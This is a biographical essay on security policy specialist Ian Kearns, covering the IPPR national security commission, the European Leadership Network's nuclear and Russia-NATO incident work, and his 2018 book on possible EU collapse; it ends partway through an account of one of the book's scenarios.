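# Ian Kearns: a career in security policy, from the IPPR to the European Leadership Network and after

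## Early career and the IPPR Commission on National Security

Ian Kearns is a British security policy specialist who has worked in a university, an IT company and several think tanks. He was deputy chair of the Commission on National Security in the 21st Century, an all-party panel that wrote an independent national security strategy for Britain. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left London think tank, ran the Commission and published its final report in 2009. Kearns then co-founded the European Leadership Network (ELN), a group of former and serving European political, military and diplomatic figures, and directed it until July 2016. His book on the possible collapse of the European Union came out in 2018, and he has since studied how the police use data. The Org's *Ian Kearns* lists him as director for the UK and Europe at Marinus Analytics, whose AI software helps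 investigators find victims of trafficking. He did nearly all of this work with other people, many of them better known, and his own contribution is often hard to measure.

### From political risk to digital government

Kearns started out as an academic and directed the graduate programme in international studies at the University of Sheffield. According to The Org, his doctorate was on methods of evaluating political risk, the likelihood that political upheaval will harm the interests of a company or government. He also holds master's degrees in international studies and modern studies. His European Leadership Network biography lists publications on the conflict in the former Yugoslavia, security in Northern Ireland, European Union enlargement and nuclear weapons.

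His other field was government technology. He was a director in the global government practice of Electronic Data Systems (EDS), an IT services firm with annual revenues of about $20 billion. According to Connect Speakers Bureau's *Ian Kearns*, his work there covered smart cities, an e-government partnership with Harvard's Kennedy School and how technology delivers "public value", an idea he returned to in his later work on policing. At the IPPR, he rose to deputy director and was acting director for a time. He oversaw its research on digital government, as well as media, energy, health and policing.

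The biographies give no dates for Sheffield or EDS, but his publications help a little. Rankless' *Ian Kearns*, an online index, lists work on digital change and centre-left values in 2001 and on progressive politics in the digital age in 2002. "Protecting the Digital Society" appeared in 2002 in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, so he was writing about technology for a security readership five years before the Commission began.

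### What a national security strategy is

A national security strategy is a government's account of the dangers it thinks the country faces, which of them matter most and how its departments will deal with them. It covers more than a defence review, in which ministers decide what armed forces the country needs, because it also requires them to weigh those forces against flood defences, disease surveillance, policing and aid. Britain had no national security strategy until March 2008, when Gordon Brown's Labour government published *The National Security Strategy of the United Kingdom*.

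Two nuclear terms recur throughout Kearns's work. Non-proliferation means stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to more states or to armed groups, and its main legal instrument is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Multilateral nuclear disarmament means reducing nuclear weapons by agreement among the states that have them. In unilateral disarmament, by contrast, one state gives up its weapons whatever the others do.

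### The Commission and its members

In *From crisis to strategy*, an article for openDemocracy, Kearns explained why a think tank would write a national security strategy when the government was preparing its own. Ministers and the press, he said, were lurching from one crisis to the next. He thought too many Western policymakers believed they could go back to business as usual once they were out of Iraq and had al-Qaida under control. He expected climate change and globalisation to go on producing new dangers long after that, and called Iraq and al-Qaida in many respects "the symptoms of this underlying reality, not its cause". He conceded that some people would find the Commission's remit too wide.

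The co-chairs were Lord Robertson, a former Labour defence secretary and secretary general of NATO, and Lord Ashdown, a former leader of the Liberal Democrats and High Representative in Bosnia. The other members included a former chief of the defence staff (Lord Guthrie), a former security and intelligence coordinator at the Cabinet Office (Sir David Omand), a former ambassador to the United Nations, a former chief constable and the president of the Royal Society. Ian Taylor, a Conservative MP and former science minister, made the panel all-party.

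The Commission lost five members between its first working paper and its final report. *The New Front Line* (Kearns and Gude, 2008), the working paper, listed eighteen members, and *Shared Responsibilities*, the final report published by IPPR in June 2009, listed thirteen. Those no longer listed were Shami Chakrabarti, director of the civil liberties group Liberty; Francesca Klug, a commissioner on the Commission for Equality and Human Rights; Mary Kaldor of the London School of Economics; David Mepham of Save the Children; and Tom Daschle, a former majority leader of the US Senate. Whatever their reasons, the remaining panel leaned more heavily towards former soldiers, officials and police. The final report still included a chapter on legitimacy, in which the members urged ministers to act within human rights and international law.

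EDS, Kearns's former employer, and Raytheon, an American arms manufacturer, supported all of the Commission's activities. Other sponsors supported particular strands. Booz & Co and the energy company E.ON supported the work on energy and infrastructure, De La Rue supported the work on borders and identity, and National Grid and the regulator Ofcom supported the work on resilience. Britain's aid department and the Swedish foreign ministry helped to fund the work on conflict prevention, while Amnesty International UK and the law firm Clifford Chance helped to fund a series of lectures. Several of these sponsors had a commercial stake in what the Commission might recommend. The members declared that the views in the report were theirs alone, and some of their defence proposals were unlikely to appeal to an arms company.

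The work took two years and included working papers, calls for evidence during 2008 and an interim report that November. Kearns led the IPPR staff who ran the programme and contributed to the drafting, and he edited the working papers. This gave him considerable influence over what the Commission's members read for their meetings, but it does not make him the author of the conclusions, which the Commission published in the name of every member.

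### "The New Front Line"

The best source for Kearns's own thinking is therefore the February 2008 working paper he wrote with Ken Gude of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. It carries a notice that the views are the authors' and not the Commission's.

Kearns and Gude argued that security is about much more than terrorism, and that the old idea of a single front line where the armed forces hold off a foreign enemy is outdated. They saw front lines in Afghanistan but also in British neighbourhoods, power stations and hospitals. They traced the change to five causes: globalisation and the spread of power it brings, poverty and failing states, climate change, political Islam, and the fragility of modern economies.

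They wrote most about the spread of power, which they saw happening in three ways. Power was moving between states, towards China, India and the energy exporters. It was also moving from states to other groups, because cheap technology gave terrorists and criminal networks a reach that only governments used to have. And states were coming to depend on one another's decisions, so a British minister could do little alone about a pandemic or a gas shortage. As evidence of fragility, they cited the floods of summer 2007 and private companies' ownership of about 80 per cent of the country's important infrastructure. Companies had cut stocks and spare capacity to save money, and one failure could now set off others.

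They concluded from this that a government should combine military, economic and social instruments, work with businesses and community groups as well as allies, and make its decision-making more open. They saw legitimacy as practically useful, reasoning that people who think a policy is fair will help to carry it out.

The evidence is uneven. To show that terrorism was growing deadlier, Kearns and Gude cited the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 (six dead), the attacks on two American embassies in 1998 (220) and those of 11 September 2001 (2,986), but three attacks picked for their notoriety are weak evidence of a trend. They also dismissed as "extraordinarily complacent" the analyst Robin Frost's argument that people overstate the risk of nuclear terrorism. They warned that on current trends Iran could have nuclear weapons by 2015, which did not happen. Their broader case depends less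 on terrorism than these passages suggest, since they also wrote that climate change might quickly come to dwarf it as a security issue.

### The interim report, November 2008

The Commission took over much of this framework. Its interim report, *Shared Destinies*, appeared on 27 November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis and a few months after Russia's war with Georgia. In its online summary of the report, the IPPR listed the drivers of change as globalisation, demographic change, poverty and inequality, climate change, and scientific and technological change. Science and technology, which the working paper had treated as part of globalisation, were now a separate driver.

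The members then made thirteen observations. They expected a world population of 9.2 billion by 2050, with only 1.25 billion in developed countries, and concluded that the West would no longer be the pivotal region in world affairs. Weak and unstable states outnumbered strong and stable ones by more than two to one. Conflict had driven more people from their homes than at any time since the early 1990s. The world had entered "a second and far more dangerous nuclear age", in which more states wanted nuclear weapons, terrorists were seeking them and stocks of nuclear material were poorly guarded. The members also worried that lone individuals with scientific training might carry out a biological attack.

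The commissioners thought a direct attack on Britain by another state was a remote possibility, though they would not rule it out. In their final report, they called disorderly states a greater threat to international peace than war between states. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has made that ranking look wrong, at least for Europe.

Ten of the 30 recommendations concerned nuclear weapons. The members believed that the world could not safely rely on nuclear deterrence in the long run, and wanted policy to aim for a world without nuclear weapons. As steps towards that goal, they proposed tougher monitoring under the NPT, more money for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and a contribution to an international fuel bank that would supply countries with reactor fuel. They also wanted ministers to fund informal talks among former senior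 officials and experts from eight nuclear-armed states, including India, Pakistan and Israel. Kearns later built an organisation in which former ministers and officials from different countries held talks, but there is no evidence that he took the idea from this proposal.

The commission's members reasoned that a country needs much the same arrangements to detect and contain a deliberate release of disease as a natural outbreak, and they planned for both. Their main proposal was a new treaty, a Global Compact for Infectious Diseases. Under it, governments would set up a network of research centres, share surveillance data, harmonise laboratory and regulatory standards and greatly expand the production of important drugs and vaccines. They also proposed an international panel of scientists, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to warn policymakers about discoveries in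 biology with implications for security.

### The final report, June 2009

By the time the Commission finished, the recession had changed the debate. *Shared Responsibilities* contains more than 90 recommendations, many of them shaped by the question of what Britain could still afford.

The members saw a "black hole" in the defence budget and wanted ministers to rethink more than £24 billion of planned spending. They wanted to re-examine the Astute submarines, the Type 45 destroyers, two planned aircraft carriers and the Joint Strike Fighters that would fly from them. They argued that Britain should stop trying to keep a small version of every American capability, and instead specialise and rely on European allies for the rest. They also wanted new money for cyber warfare, special forces, heavy-lift aircraft and command systems, and more service personnel overall.

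Specialising is safe only if Britain can rely on its allies. The Commission considered five options for Britain's alliances, from carrying on as before to acting alone, and chose much closer European defence cooperation inside NATO. The members admitted that relying on others carries risks, but thought it riskier to take the United States for granted. In a warning that has held up better than their ranking of threats, they said that without closer cooperation, a future crisis could leave Europe more exposed than at any time since the Second World War if American interests lay elsewhere.

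The most delicate subject was Trident, the submarine-based missile system that carries Britain's nuclear weapons. The members agreed that Britain still needed a minimum deterrent, but not that it had to be a like-for-like replacement. They asked for a review of the alternatives, including running the existing submarines beyond 2024. Design work would continue in the meantime, and Parliament would vote again before any further major decision. Alex Glennie, one of the IPPR researchers on the project, wrote in Progressive Britain that the diplomatic reason for delaying the decision until 2012–2014, when Britain would have to sign the building contracts, was to avoid prejudging multilateral disarmament talks.

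The other nuclear proposals built on those of 2008. The members wanted every NPT state to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to any location with nuclear material. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, so they proposed a verification mechanism and a permanent organisation like the one that polices the ban on chemical weapons.

On energy, they feared that Britain's growing dependence on gas from mainland Europe would expose it to blackmail. They asked the government to set a target date for building a strategic gas reserve, because private companies would not build one. They also asked it to press for a single European gas market that no supplier could divide.

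Their most specific proposals concerned the machinery of government. They proposed a National Security Council chaired by the prime minister, a Strategic Review of Security every five years in place of occasional defence reviews, and a single security budget across all departments. The budget was meant to give the council some control over spending, since ministers could see what they were giving up when they bought a destroyer instead of a vaccine stockpile, and could move the money.

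Both reports present technology mainly as a source of weakness. Advances in computing and biology were making cyber-crime, cyber-terrorism and new kinds of biological warfare more likely, and essential services increasingly depended on software and satellites that few people had checked. Some of the proposed remedies were also technical. They included a European programme to write basic software modules, such as simple operating systems, using formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its designers specified), and to release them free under an open-source licence. Another proposal was a volunteer "Neighbourhood Watch" of system administrators and ethical hackers. These ideas are close to Kearns's earlier interests, but it is unclear who proposed them, as the panel also included Jim Norton, a former head of the Radio Communications Agency.

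### Reception

The first complaint came from BASIC, a think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, after it attended the launch of the interim report, where Robertson and Ashdown spoke. *Shared destinies*, BASIC's note on the meeting, complained that nuclear proliferation came up several times "but was never properly explored". That may well be a fair description of the meeting, but it would be a harsh verdict on the report, since a third of the recommendations dealt with the subject.

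The final report got more attention, most of it for the parts about military hardware. *Re-think urged on UK nuclear deterrent* (Cordon, 2009), a Press Association story carried by The Independent, led with Trident and the £24 billion and mentioned the National Security Council much further down. The BBC's headline, preserved in European Sources Online's *It is time for hard choices on defence policy* (2009), was that the UK "must slash defence spending". The Commission had been more careful, arguing that the debate was jumping too fast to cuts and tax rises and that ministers should first work out how to get more from what they already spent. But the headline was predictable, because the Commission had named four big weapons programmes during a recession.

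Bill Rammell, a defence minister, welcomed the report and played down the disagreement. He said that the government kept Trident under constant review and that the Commission was asking for much the same. His account favoured the government, which was still committed to the replacement policy it had set out two years earlier.

Kate Hudson, chair of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), was less satisfied. She welcomed a review of Trident but regretted that the Commission had looked only for cheaper nuclear weapons and had not considered doing without them. She also saw value in who was calling for the review, saying one could hardly imagine a group more reflective of the defence establishment. The arms industry objected too. Ian Godden, head of the aerospace trade association, said the IPPR was proposing cuts for budgetary reasons rather than on the basis of a fully argued security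 case, as Smith reported in *IPPR report fails to address underlying issue in UK defense, says industry* (2009).

### The Commission and the 2010 strategy

A Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition took office in May 2010 and published a new National Security Strategy and a Strategic Defence and Security Review that October. In a press release that week, *SDSR*, the IPPR said the government had adopted some of the Commission's recommendations, citing the National Security Council and a review that went beyond defence. The IPPR was assessing its own influence, and it wrote before the government had released its proposals.

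The council is the closest match. David Cameron's government set one up at once, and he chaired its first meeting on 12 May 2010. According to the official announcement, *National Security Council Established*, its remit covered energy and international development as well as defence and foreign affairs, much as the Commission had wanted. But the Conservatives had promised a council before the election, as Matt Ross reported in Civil Service World. Civil Service Quarterly's *10 years of the National Security Council* (2020) traces the idea to Cameron and a group of advisers that included Pauline Neville-Jones, a former head of the Joint Intelligence Committee. Researchers writing for an LSE blog also say the Conservatives developed the plan in opposition. The Commission's ideas could have reached the party through Ian Taylor, a Conservative who sat on the Commission, but this doesn't show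 that anyone in the party used them.

The review's wider scope is even weaker evidence. Lord Palmer of Childs Hill, a Liberal Democrat peer, later pointed out in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2015) that only two of the eight most serious threats in the 2010 strategy were directly military. The rest included pandemics, climate change, cyberattacks and organised crime. Kearns and the Commission would have recognised that list, but so would the Labour ministers who published their own broad strategy in March 2008, eight months before the Commission's interim report. By 2010 many people in Whitehall thought about security this way.

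The Commission had less success with its less popular recommendations. The IPPR said the government had yet to act on several recommendations, including a single security budget, the inclusion of Trident in the review, and a rethink of the carriers, fighters and destroyers. The 2010 strategy also left unsettled the question of alliances, which the Commission had considered at length. In March 2012 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy concluded that the strategy should address more fundamental questions about Britain's role in the world and its relationship with the United States, according to UK Parliament's *Joint Committee publishes review of the National Security Strategy 2010* (2012).

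After leaving the IPPR, Kearns joined RUSI as a senior research fellow, and in 2010 he served that committee as a specialist adviser, one of the outside experts who help parliamentary committees with their inquiries. The committee dates from January 2010 and held its first evidence session with ministers that March, as UK Parliament's *Home and Defence Secretaries give evidence on security strategy* (2010) records. His ELN biography and HuffPost's *Dr Ian Kearns* both mention the post, but neither describes the advice he gave.

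## Founding and directing the European Leadership Network, 2010 to 2016

The European Leadership Network grew out of an American campaign for nuclear disarmament, led by people who had spent much of their careers in charge of nuclear weapons. In January 2007 the Wall Street Journal published "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons", an article by two Republican former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and two Democrats, the former defence secretary William Perry and the former senator Sam Nunn. They warned that nuclear deterrence could still fail and set out steps for reducing the danger. Former leaders in other countries wrote supporting articles, and in April 2009 President Obama adopted the goal of a world without nuclear weapons in a speech in Prague.

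### From an article to a network

Des Browne, Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, was an early convert to disarmament. While in office he spoke in support of it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and he thinks he was the first defence minister to address the conference. After he left the ministry, he was invited to chair a group of senior parliamentarians with the same aim. In an interview with the ELN's founders in *The ELN at 10* (Browne and Shetty, 2021), he recalled replying that nobody could chair such people, but that he would convene them.

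The result was the Top Level Group, a cross-party body that began work in October 2009, according to the European Leadership Network's *History and mission statement*. It included almost everyone who had been foreign or defence secretary in the previous 20 years. The members favoured multilateral disarmament in small steps. They wanted the United States to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, and governments to agree a new treaty to end production of the uranium and plutonium used in bombs.

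In March 2010 Browne took a European delegation to Washington to discuss nuclear policy with the Obama administration. According to Pugwash (2013), an association of scientists and public figures that took part, the delegation included former ministers from Norway, the Czech Republic and Italy, and Shatabhisha Shetty, the Top Level Group's researcher, went as one of two rapporteurs. Browne later complained that on an early visit to the United States, possibly this one, people kept telling him what Europe thought. He said American organisations would invite a few Europeans and treat their views as Europe's.

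He and Shetty wrote to the European politicians who had signed articles supporting the 2007 appeal, including the Russians, and were surprised at how many were interested. On 13 April 2010, during Obama's Nuclear Security Summit, 40 senior European politicians, military figures and diplomats issued a joint warning about nuclear dangers in the Top Level Group of UK Parliamentarians' *Statement by European Statesmen Released to Coincide with Nuclear Summit* (2010). The group set up the network with RUSI, the defence think tank, according to *The European Leadership Network* (2011), a notice in the journal Cadmus.

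Accounts of the founding of the European Leadership Network (ELN) give two dates, one for its first meeting and one for its incorporation. The network first met on 16 June 2010 in Parliament's Portcullis House, where the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt spoke, according to the UK Government's *Working towards a world without nuclear weapons* (2010). It became a company on 8 February 2011, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for European Leadership Network*. The ELN counts its anniversaries from 2011.

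Kearns was a co-founder of the ELN in the sense that he helped to set up the organisation, with its staff and publications, around an existing network of former ministers. The ELN names Browne, Shetty and Kearns as its three founders, but in their joint account the idea and the letters came from Browne and Shetty, and Kearns arrived as the first director to build up research and advocacy. He had joined RUSI after leaving the IPPR, so he may have helped earlier, though none of the three mentions it. He was in charge by 1 November 2011, when the ELN called him its chief executive in a notice for Kearns (2011), in *Force Modernisation Trends in Nuclear Armed States*.

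### Research, advocacy and money

The ELN takes no collective positions. A group of members and staff researchers studies a problem and writes recommendations, then asks other members to support them by signing a statement or raising the matter in speeches and meetings. Members who disagree don't sign. Browne defended this arrangement by arguing that consensus reduces everything to the lowest common denominator. Kearns had the more practical objection that consensus takes too long if everyone has to approve every idea.

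Kearns found the lack of a strong collective European voice "embarrassing", and he admired the work of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that Nunn had co-founded. He thought objective research and advocacy worked better together, because advocates needed good research to draw on and, if well connected, could get it in front of ministers. Many think tanks, he said, believed they had to choose between the two. He called the ELN "an implied criticism of the think tank industry", in which many researchers stop work on a project once they publish the report.

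Researchers who need former ministers to sign their recommendations have a reason to write things that former ministers will sign, a risk Kearns did not discuss in the interview. An outsider can't tell much from the signatures, since the ELN doesn't publish a list of members who declined. Kearns would probably answer that weak research soon loses its audience. He did say that advocacy has no reach unless it is well grounded.

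The ELN, which was intended to give Europe its own voice, got its money mainly from foundations, many of them American. NTI, where Browne became vice chairman, was an early backer. Other funders included the Ploughshares Fund, the Hewlett Foundation and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, and in March 2015 the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a two-year grant.

### The nuclear paper of 2011

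Kearns did his main piece of nuclear research in these years for BASIC, the disarmament think tank, rather than for the ELN. BASIC was running a cross-party inquiry into Trident, chaired by the Conservative former defence and foreign secretary Malcolm Rifkind, the former Liberal Democrat leader Menzies Campbell and Browne. Kearns wrote the inquiry's first paper, *Beyond the UK: Trends in the Other Nuclear Armed States*, which BASIC published on 31 October 2011.

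He found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state was planning for a future without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all had major programmes to develop or modernise their nuclear forces. Israel was on course to build an intercontinental missile, and several states wanted smaller warheads for battlefield use. He also thought that New START, the arms treaty Obama and President Medvedev signed in 2010, had so many loopholes that it would do little for disarmament.

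According to the paper, as reported in DW's *Nuclear spending* (2011), the United States expected to spend more than $700 billion on nuclear weapons over ten years and another $92 billion on new warheads, while Russia planned to spend $70 billion on missiles, submarines and aircraft. Anthony Seaboyer of the Royal Military College of Canada agreed with the paper about New START, telling DW that nearly all the cuts fell on weapons due for retirement anyway. But Xenia Dormandy of Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, told DW that she thought a new arms race between the established nuclear powers was extremely unlikely, although she expected China, India and Pakistan to keep expanding their arsenals.

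The paper was awkward for the campaign that had produced the ELN, because the network's own director was reporting, two and a half years after the Prague speech, that the governments with nuclear weapons were not doing what the former statesmen had urged.

### Widening the remit

At the end of 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea, the ELN decided to broaden its work from nuclear weapons to European security as a whole. It dropped "for Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation" from its company name on 1 July 2014. Browne explained that talks with Russians about nuclear weapons tended to widen to ballistic missiles and NATO's superiority in conventional forces, because the Russians saw their nuclear weapons as making up for that superiority. Browne had also co-chaired *Building Mutual Security in the Euro-Atlantic Region*, a 2013 project whose report was published by NTI, with the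 former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger.

According to ELN staff who interviewed the founders, nobody took the decision lightly, because they had to balance the different priorities of a growing membership against the need to keep the work focused. Members from southern Europe and Turkey worried about North Africa and the Middle East, while many northern members focused on the Arctic.

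Kearns already had wide interests. In 2013 he and Douglas Alexander, then Labour's shadow foreign secretary, edited *Influencing Tomorrow*, a book on future challenges for British foreign policy. The ELN's best-known publication under his direction came out in 2014 and was more about aircraft and ships than warheads.

### "Dangerous Brinkmanship"

In November 2014 the ELN published *Dangerous Brinkmanship* (Frear, Kulesa and Kearns, 2014), a list of close encounters between Russian and Western forces over the previous eight months. Kearns compiled it with Thomas Frear, a researcher at the ELN, and Łukasz Kulesa, its research director. They drew on newspapers, official statements, aviation websites and, in one case, a Twitter post by the Latvian army. The incidents were already public, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Military 'near misses' rise dramatically between Russia and NATO* pointed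 out, but *Dangerous Brinkmanship* brought them together and graded each one.

They used three grades:

| Grade | What it meant | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | A high probability of casualties or of a direct military confrontation | 3 |
| Serious | More aggressive or unusually provocative than past encounters, with a higher risk of escalation | 11 |
| Near-routine | Broadly within the established pattern, such as shadowing a reconnaissance flight | 25 |

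In the first high-risk incident, on 3 March 2014, a Scandinavian Airlines plane with 132 passengers had just left Copenhagen for Rome when it met a Russian reconnaissance aircraft about 50 miles south-east of Malmö. The Russian crew had switched off their transponder, the device that transmits an aircraft's position. Frear and his co-authors believed that only good visibility and alert pilots had prevented a collision. The other two high-risk cases were the abduction of an Estonian security officer by Russian agents and Sweden's hunt for a suspected foreign submarine near Stockholm.

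One serious incident came on 12 April, when an unarmed Russian fighter made 12 passes of an American warship, the USS Donald Cook, in the Black Sea. The authors worried that if the aircraft were armed next time, the ship's commander might fire on it in self-defence.

They thought the Russian conduct was probably deliberate and meant to test how quickly NATO responded, intimidate neighbours, and warn Sweden and Finland against joining the alliance. If Russia did intend to deter those two countries, it failed, since both joined after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

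The first recommendation was for Russia's leaders to reconsider the drawbacks and risks of their more assertive posture, with Western diplomats trying to persuade them. The second was for all sides to show military and political restraint, which included giving NATO crews clear rules for handling encounters. The third was for the armed forces to communicate better, through reliable channels for use after an incident and perhaps a special arrangement for the Baltic under which governments would exchange information on deployments and observe one another's exercises.

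### How good was the evidence?

The list begins in March 2014 and includes no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot show that encounters were becoming more common. The authors relied on official figures for that claim. NATO had intercepted Russian aircraft more than 100 times by late October, three times as often as in 2013. Estonia had recorded six violations of its airspace in 2014, compared with seven in total from 2006 to 2013. These figures are better evidence than the list, which was built from press reports. The authors noted that NATO governments had recently begun telling the press more about Russian activity, which would make the list longer even if the number of encounters stayed the same.

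The totals are also rough. One near-routine entry covers a series of airspace violations over an Estonian island between May and August, and one serious entry covers three days of Russian air exercises from the Atlantic to the Black Sea. Counting flights instead of entries would have given very different totals.

The Russian researcher Yermakov (2014), writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, made a more political complaint, calling the brief "inherently biased", although he found it useful as a digest. He said that the SAS pilots had received a warning about the unidentified aircraft straight after take-off, that visibility was excellent and that the planes passed about 90 metres apart. These details make the encounter less sudden than Frear and his colleagues suggested, but hardly safe, since airliners normally keep about 300 metres apart vertically.

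Yermakov also alleged double standards. In his view, the authors treated it as Russian aggression both when NATO fighters intercepted a Russian plane and when Russian fighters intercepted an American one. Two of the paper's entries support him better than his own examples do. In May 2014 British fighters made "several" passes of a Russian warship in the Baltic, and the authors graded this near-routine. When a Russian fighter made twelve passes of the USS Donald Cook, they graded it serious. Twelve passes may well be worse than "several", but they didn't explain the difference in grading.

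His other main charge, that they had left out NATO's exercises, is mostly wrong. They mentioned the exercises and NATO's extra deployments, and thought that more activity "on all sides" made further encounters likely. Yermakov agreed with the calls for restraint and better communication, but rejected the first recommendation because he thought Western governments should reconsider their own behaviour as well.

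### The case for talking to Russia

The European Leadership Network's *Russia* (2015) recorded 27 more incidents that its researchers had identified by March 2015. Two were serious, including another near-collision with an SAS airliner. By November 2015 the total had passed 60, and Kearns used it to argue for a specific agreement.

Kearns wanted NATO and Russia to negotiate a memorandum on how their aircraft and ships should behave when they met. The proposal came from a task force of senior Russians and other Europeans that the ELN had helped to convene, and 78 former and serving leaders supported it. The model was a 2014 agreement between the United States and China, which set radio frequencies and signals for crews to use, listed actions to avoid (such as aiming weapons at the other side) and required senior officers to meet each year to review how it was working.

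In his Arms Control Today article *Avoiding War in Europe* (2015), Kearns explained the danger by imagining that the SAS plane had crashed. Western governments would have demanded that Russia stop flying with transponders off. President Putin would have offered condolences, pointed out that Western military aircraft did the same, and refused to back down in front of his own public. NATO would then have had to suspend civilian flights or start intercepting Russian planes by force. Kearns thought a war that neither side wanted could begin this way.

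He took three objections seriously. Some military commanders told him privately that such encounters had been routine in the Cold War and that professional crews could handle them. He replied that many more commanders disagreed, and that relying on a pilot's split-second decision was needlessly dangerous. Diplomats and politicians, particularly in eastern Europe, said that negotiating would reward Russian aggression and weaken deterrence. Some Russians suspected that the West wanted to talk about radio signals to avoid talking about NATO's enlargement.

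Kearns replied to the eastern Europeans that American presidents had negotiated with the Soviet Union during détente without ending the rivalry or giving up deterrence. They did so because, after the Cuban missile crisis, they no longer trusted deterrence alone to prevent a nuclear war. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed during détente in 1972, the two navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks. Kearns credited it with helping to prevent serious incidents in October 1973, when 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. It is a good example but a limited one, because rules for ships could not settle the crisis itself, and the United States still put its forces on a higher nuclear alert that month.

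He also asked why Western governments accepted such talks elsewhere. The United States had made its agreement with China and was discussing with Russia how to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. That argument answers the objection that any talks were a concession. It is less convincing to an Estonian, who might reply that Russia, unlike China, had just annexed part of a neighbouring country.

On 24 November 2015 Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border, and its pilot was killed. Kearns had been right that a fatal encounter was likely, but this one did not lead to the escalation he described. Russia responded mainly with economic sanctions, and the two governments later repaired their relations, although a single case can't rule out escalation in future encounters.

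### Did the method work?

By the standard Kearns set for other think tanks, the ELN did well. After the report came out, its staff updated its list of incidents, turned it into a proposal and found 78 prominent people to support it. The Independent's *Full list of incidents involving Russian military and Nato since March 2014* reproduced the incidents for general readers, and Kearns discussed the airliner on American public radio in MPR News' *Russia and the West* (2014).

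Changing policy was harder. When Kearns left in 2016, NATO and Russia had signed no such memorandum, the United States had not ratified the test ban treaty, and there was no treaty on bomb materials. In May 2015, 68 ELN members signed an appeal for the NPT review conference to succeed, but the conference ended without agreement. Kearns wanted joining research to advocacy to change policy in these areas, and collecting eminent signatures did not achieve that. It would be unfair to blame a small organisation, though, when relations between Russia and the West were at their worst for decades.

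### The handover in 2016

Kearns stepped down as director in July 2016, and Sir Adam Thomson, Britain's outgoing ambassador to NATO, took over that November. Browne said the ELN was completing its "founding phase", according to NTI. In his article a year earlier, Kearns had quoted Thomson as an example of the pressure on NATO to respond to Russia's nuclear threats. Thomson had said that Britain saw merit in practising the move from conventional to nuclear weapons, which NATO had not done since the Cold War.

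The ELN's income and staff tripled under Thomson, according to *A personal note from the Director of the ELN* (Thomson, 2024). In the year to February 2025 it had 15 employees and an income of £1.27 million, about 30 per cent of it from government grants (Charity Commission, *European Leadership Network*). Together, these figures suggest that Kearns had run it with about five people. On 25 March 2025 Russia declared the ELN an "undesirable" organisation, accusing it of promoting NATO's expansion and an "anti-Russian agenda" (Prosecutor General's Office of the Russian Federation, *NATO-funded European Leadership Network has been declared undesirable*, 2025). Browne and Shetty had been writing to Russians since before the network was named, but the designation exposes Russians who take part in its work to prosecution.

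## "Collapse" (2018): his warning about the end of the European Union

In April 2018, less than two years after Kearns stepped down as director of the ELN, Biteback published his book *Collapse: Europe After the European Union*. Kearns opposed Brexit, which Britain was then negotiating. For the book, he drew on the senior contacts he had made at the ELN, but he told readers that it was a personal account, not an academic one.

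Kearns wrote *Collapse* partly because he thought the EU's opponents had planned further ahead than its supporters. In a talk that summer, published as the Henry Jackson Society's *Transcript*, he said that only the Eurosceptics had thought through what a collapse would mean, and that many of them wanted one because nationalist parties would thrive afterwards. But according to Tim Oliver's review for the London School of Economics' Brexit blog, the book cites a 2014 ELN study to show that few populist and Eurosceptic parties had given any thought to the wider European order.

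### Why he thought the EU was fragile

Kearns saw the euro as the EU's main weakness. Its members shared a currency and a central bank, but each government taxed and borrowed on its own and was responsible for rescuing its own banks. When Greece and then others ran out of credit from 2010, he argued, Europe's leaders turned a dispute between lenders and borrowers into a dispute between nations. German newspapers told readers they were paying for lazy southerners, while much of the money lent to Greece went straight back to German and French banks.

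He was especially critical of the European Central Bank (ECB). In his account, as retold in the US magazine The American Interest, Ireland's finance minister was trying to avoid a rescue loan in November 2010 when the governor of the Irish central bank told a radio programme that the country needed one. Refusing the loan after that would have started a bank run. The ECB had been insisting that taxpayers cover the banks' losses, but in Cyprus it later insisted that the banks' creditors bear them. Kearns took this as proof that there had been a choice in Ireland.

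He thought the repairs since then were inadequate and called the euro "a sitting duck". Work on a banking union, under which the euro countries would supervise and rescue banks together, had stalled, and interest rates were already so low that the ECB had little room to cut them in another crisis.

Kearns also believed that President Putin wanted to destroy the EU to gain influence in eastern Europe, and that President Trump was urging individual leaders to leave it. Migration across the Mediterranean had set EU members against one another, and the Brexit campaign had shown other Eurosceptics how to use such failures.

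### Six triggers

Kearns described six events that could start a collapse:

| Trigger | How it could bring down the EU |
|---|---|
| A recession | Lenders lose confidence in governments that already have high debts |
| A new financial crisis | Banks fail in a country, most likely Italy, whose government cannot afford to rescue them |
| A Eurosceptic victory in a large euro country | Investors withdraw their money for fear that the country will leave the euro |
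| The secession of a rich region, such as Catalonia | The rest of Spain cannot service the national debt |
| The end of the EU's 2016 migration deal with Turkey | Arrivals rise, governments close their borders and Eurosceptic parties gain votes |
| A backlash against closer integration | Voters reject a fiscal union, in which the euro countries would pool some of their budgets and debts |

He said there were many other possible triggers, such as terrorists setting off a radioactive bomb in a European city. He also expected one trigger to set off another. If Turkey let migrants through, for instance, a Eurosceptic party might win an election and frighten the bond markets.

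### From an election to a divided continent

Of the scenarios in the talk, he worked out the Eurosceptic victory most fully. In it, a party wins power in France or Italy after promising a referendum on leaving the euro, followed by an orderly change of currency on a set date. Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, had said this could be done "without breaking the dishes".

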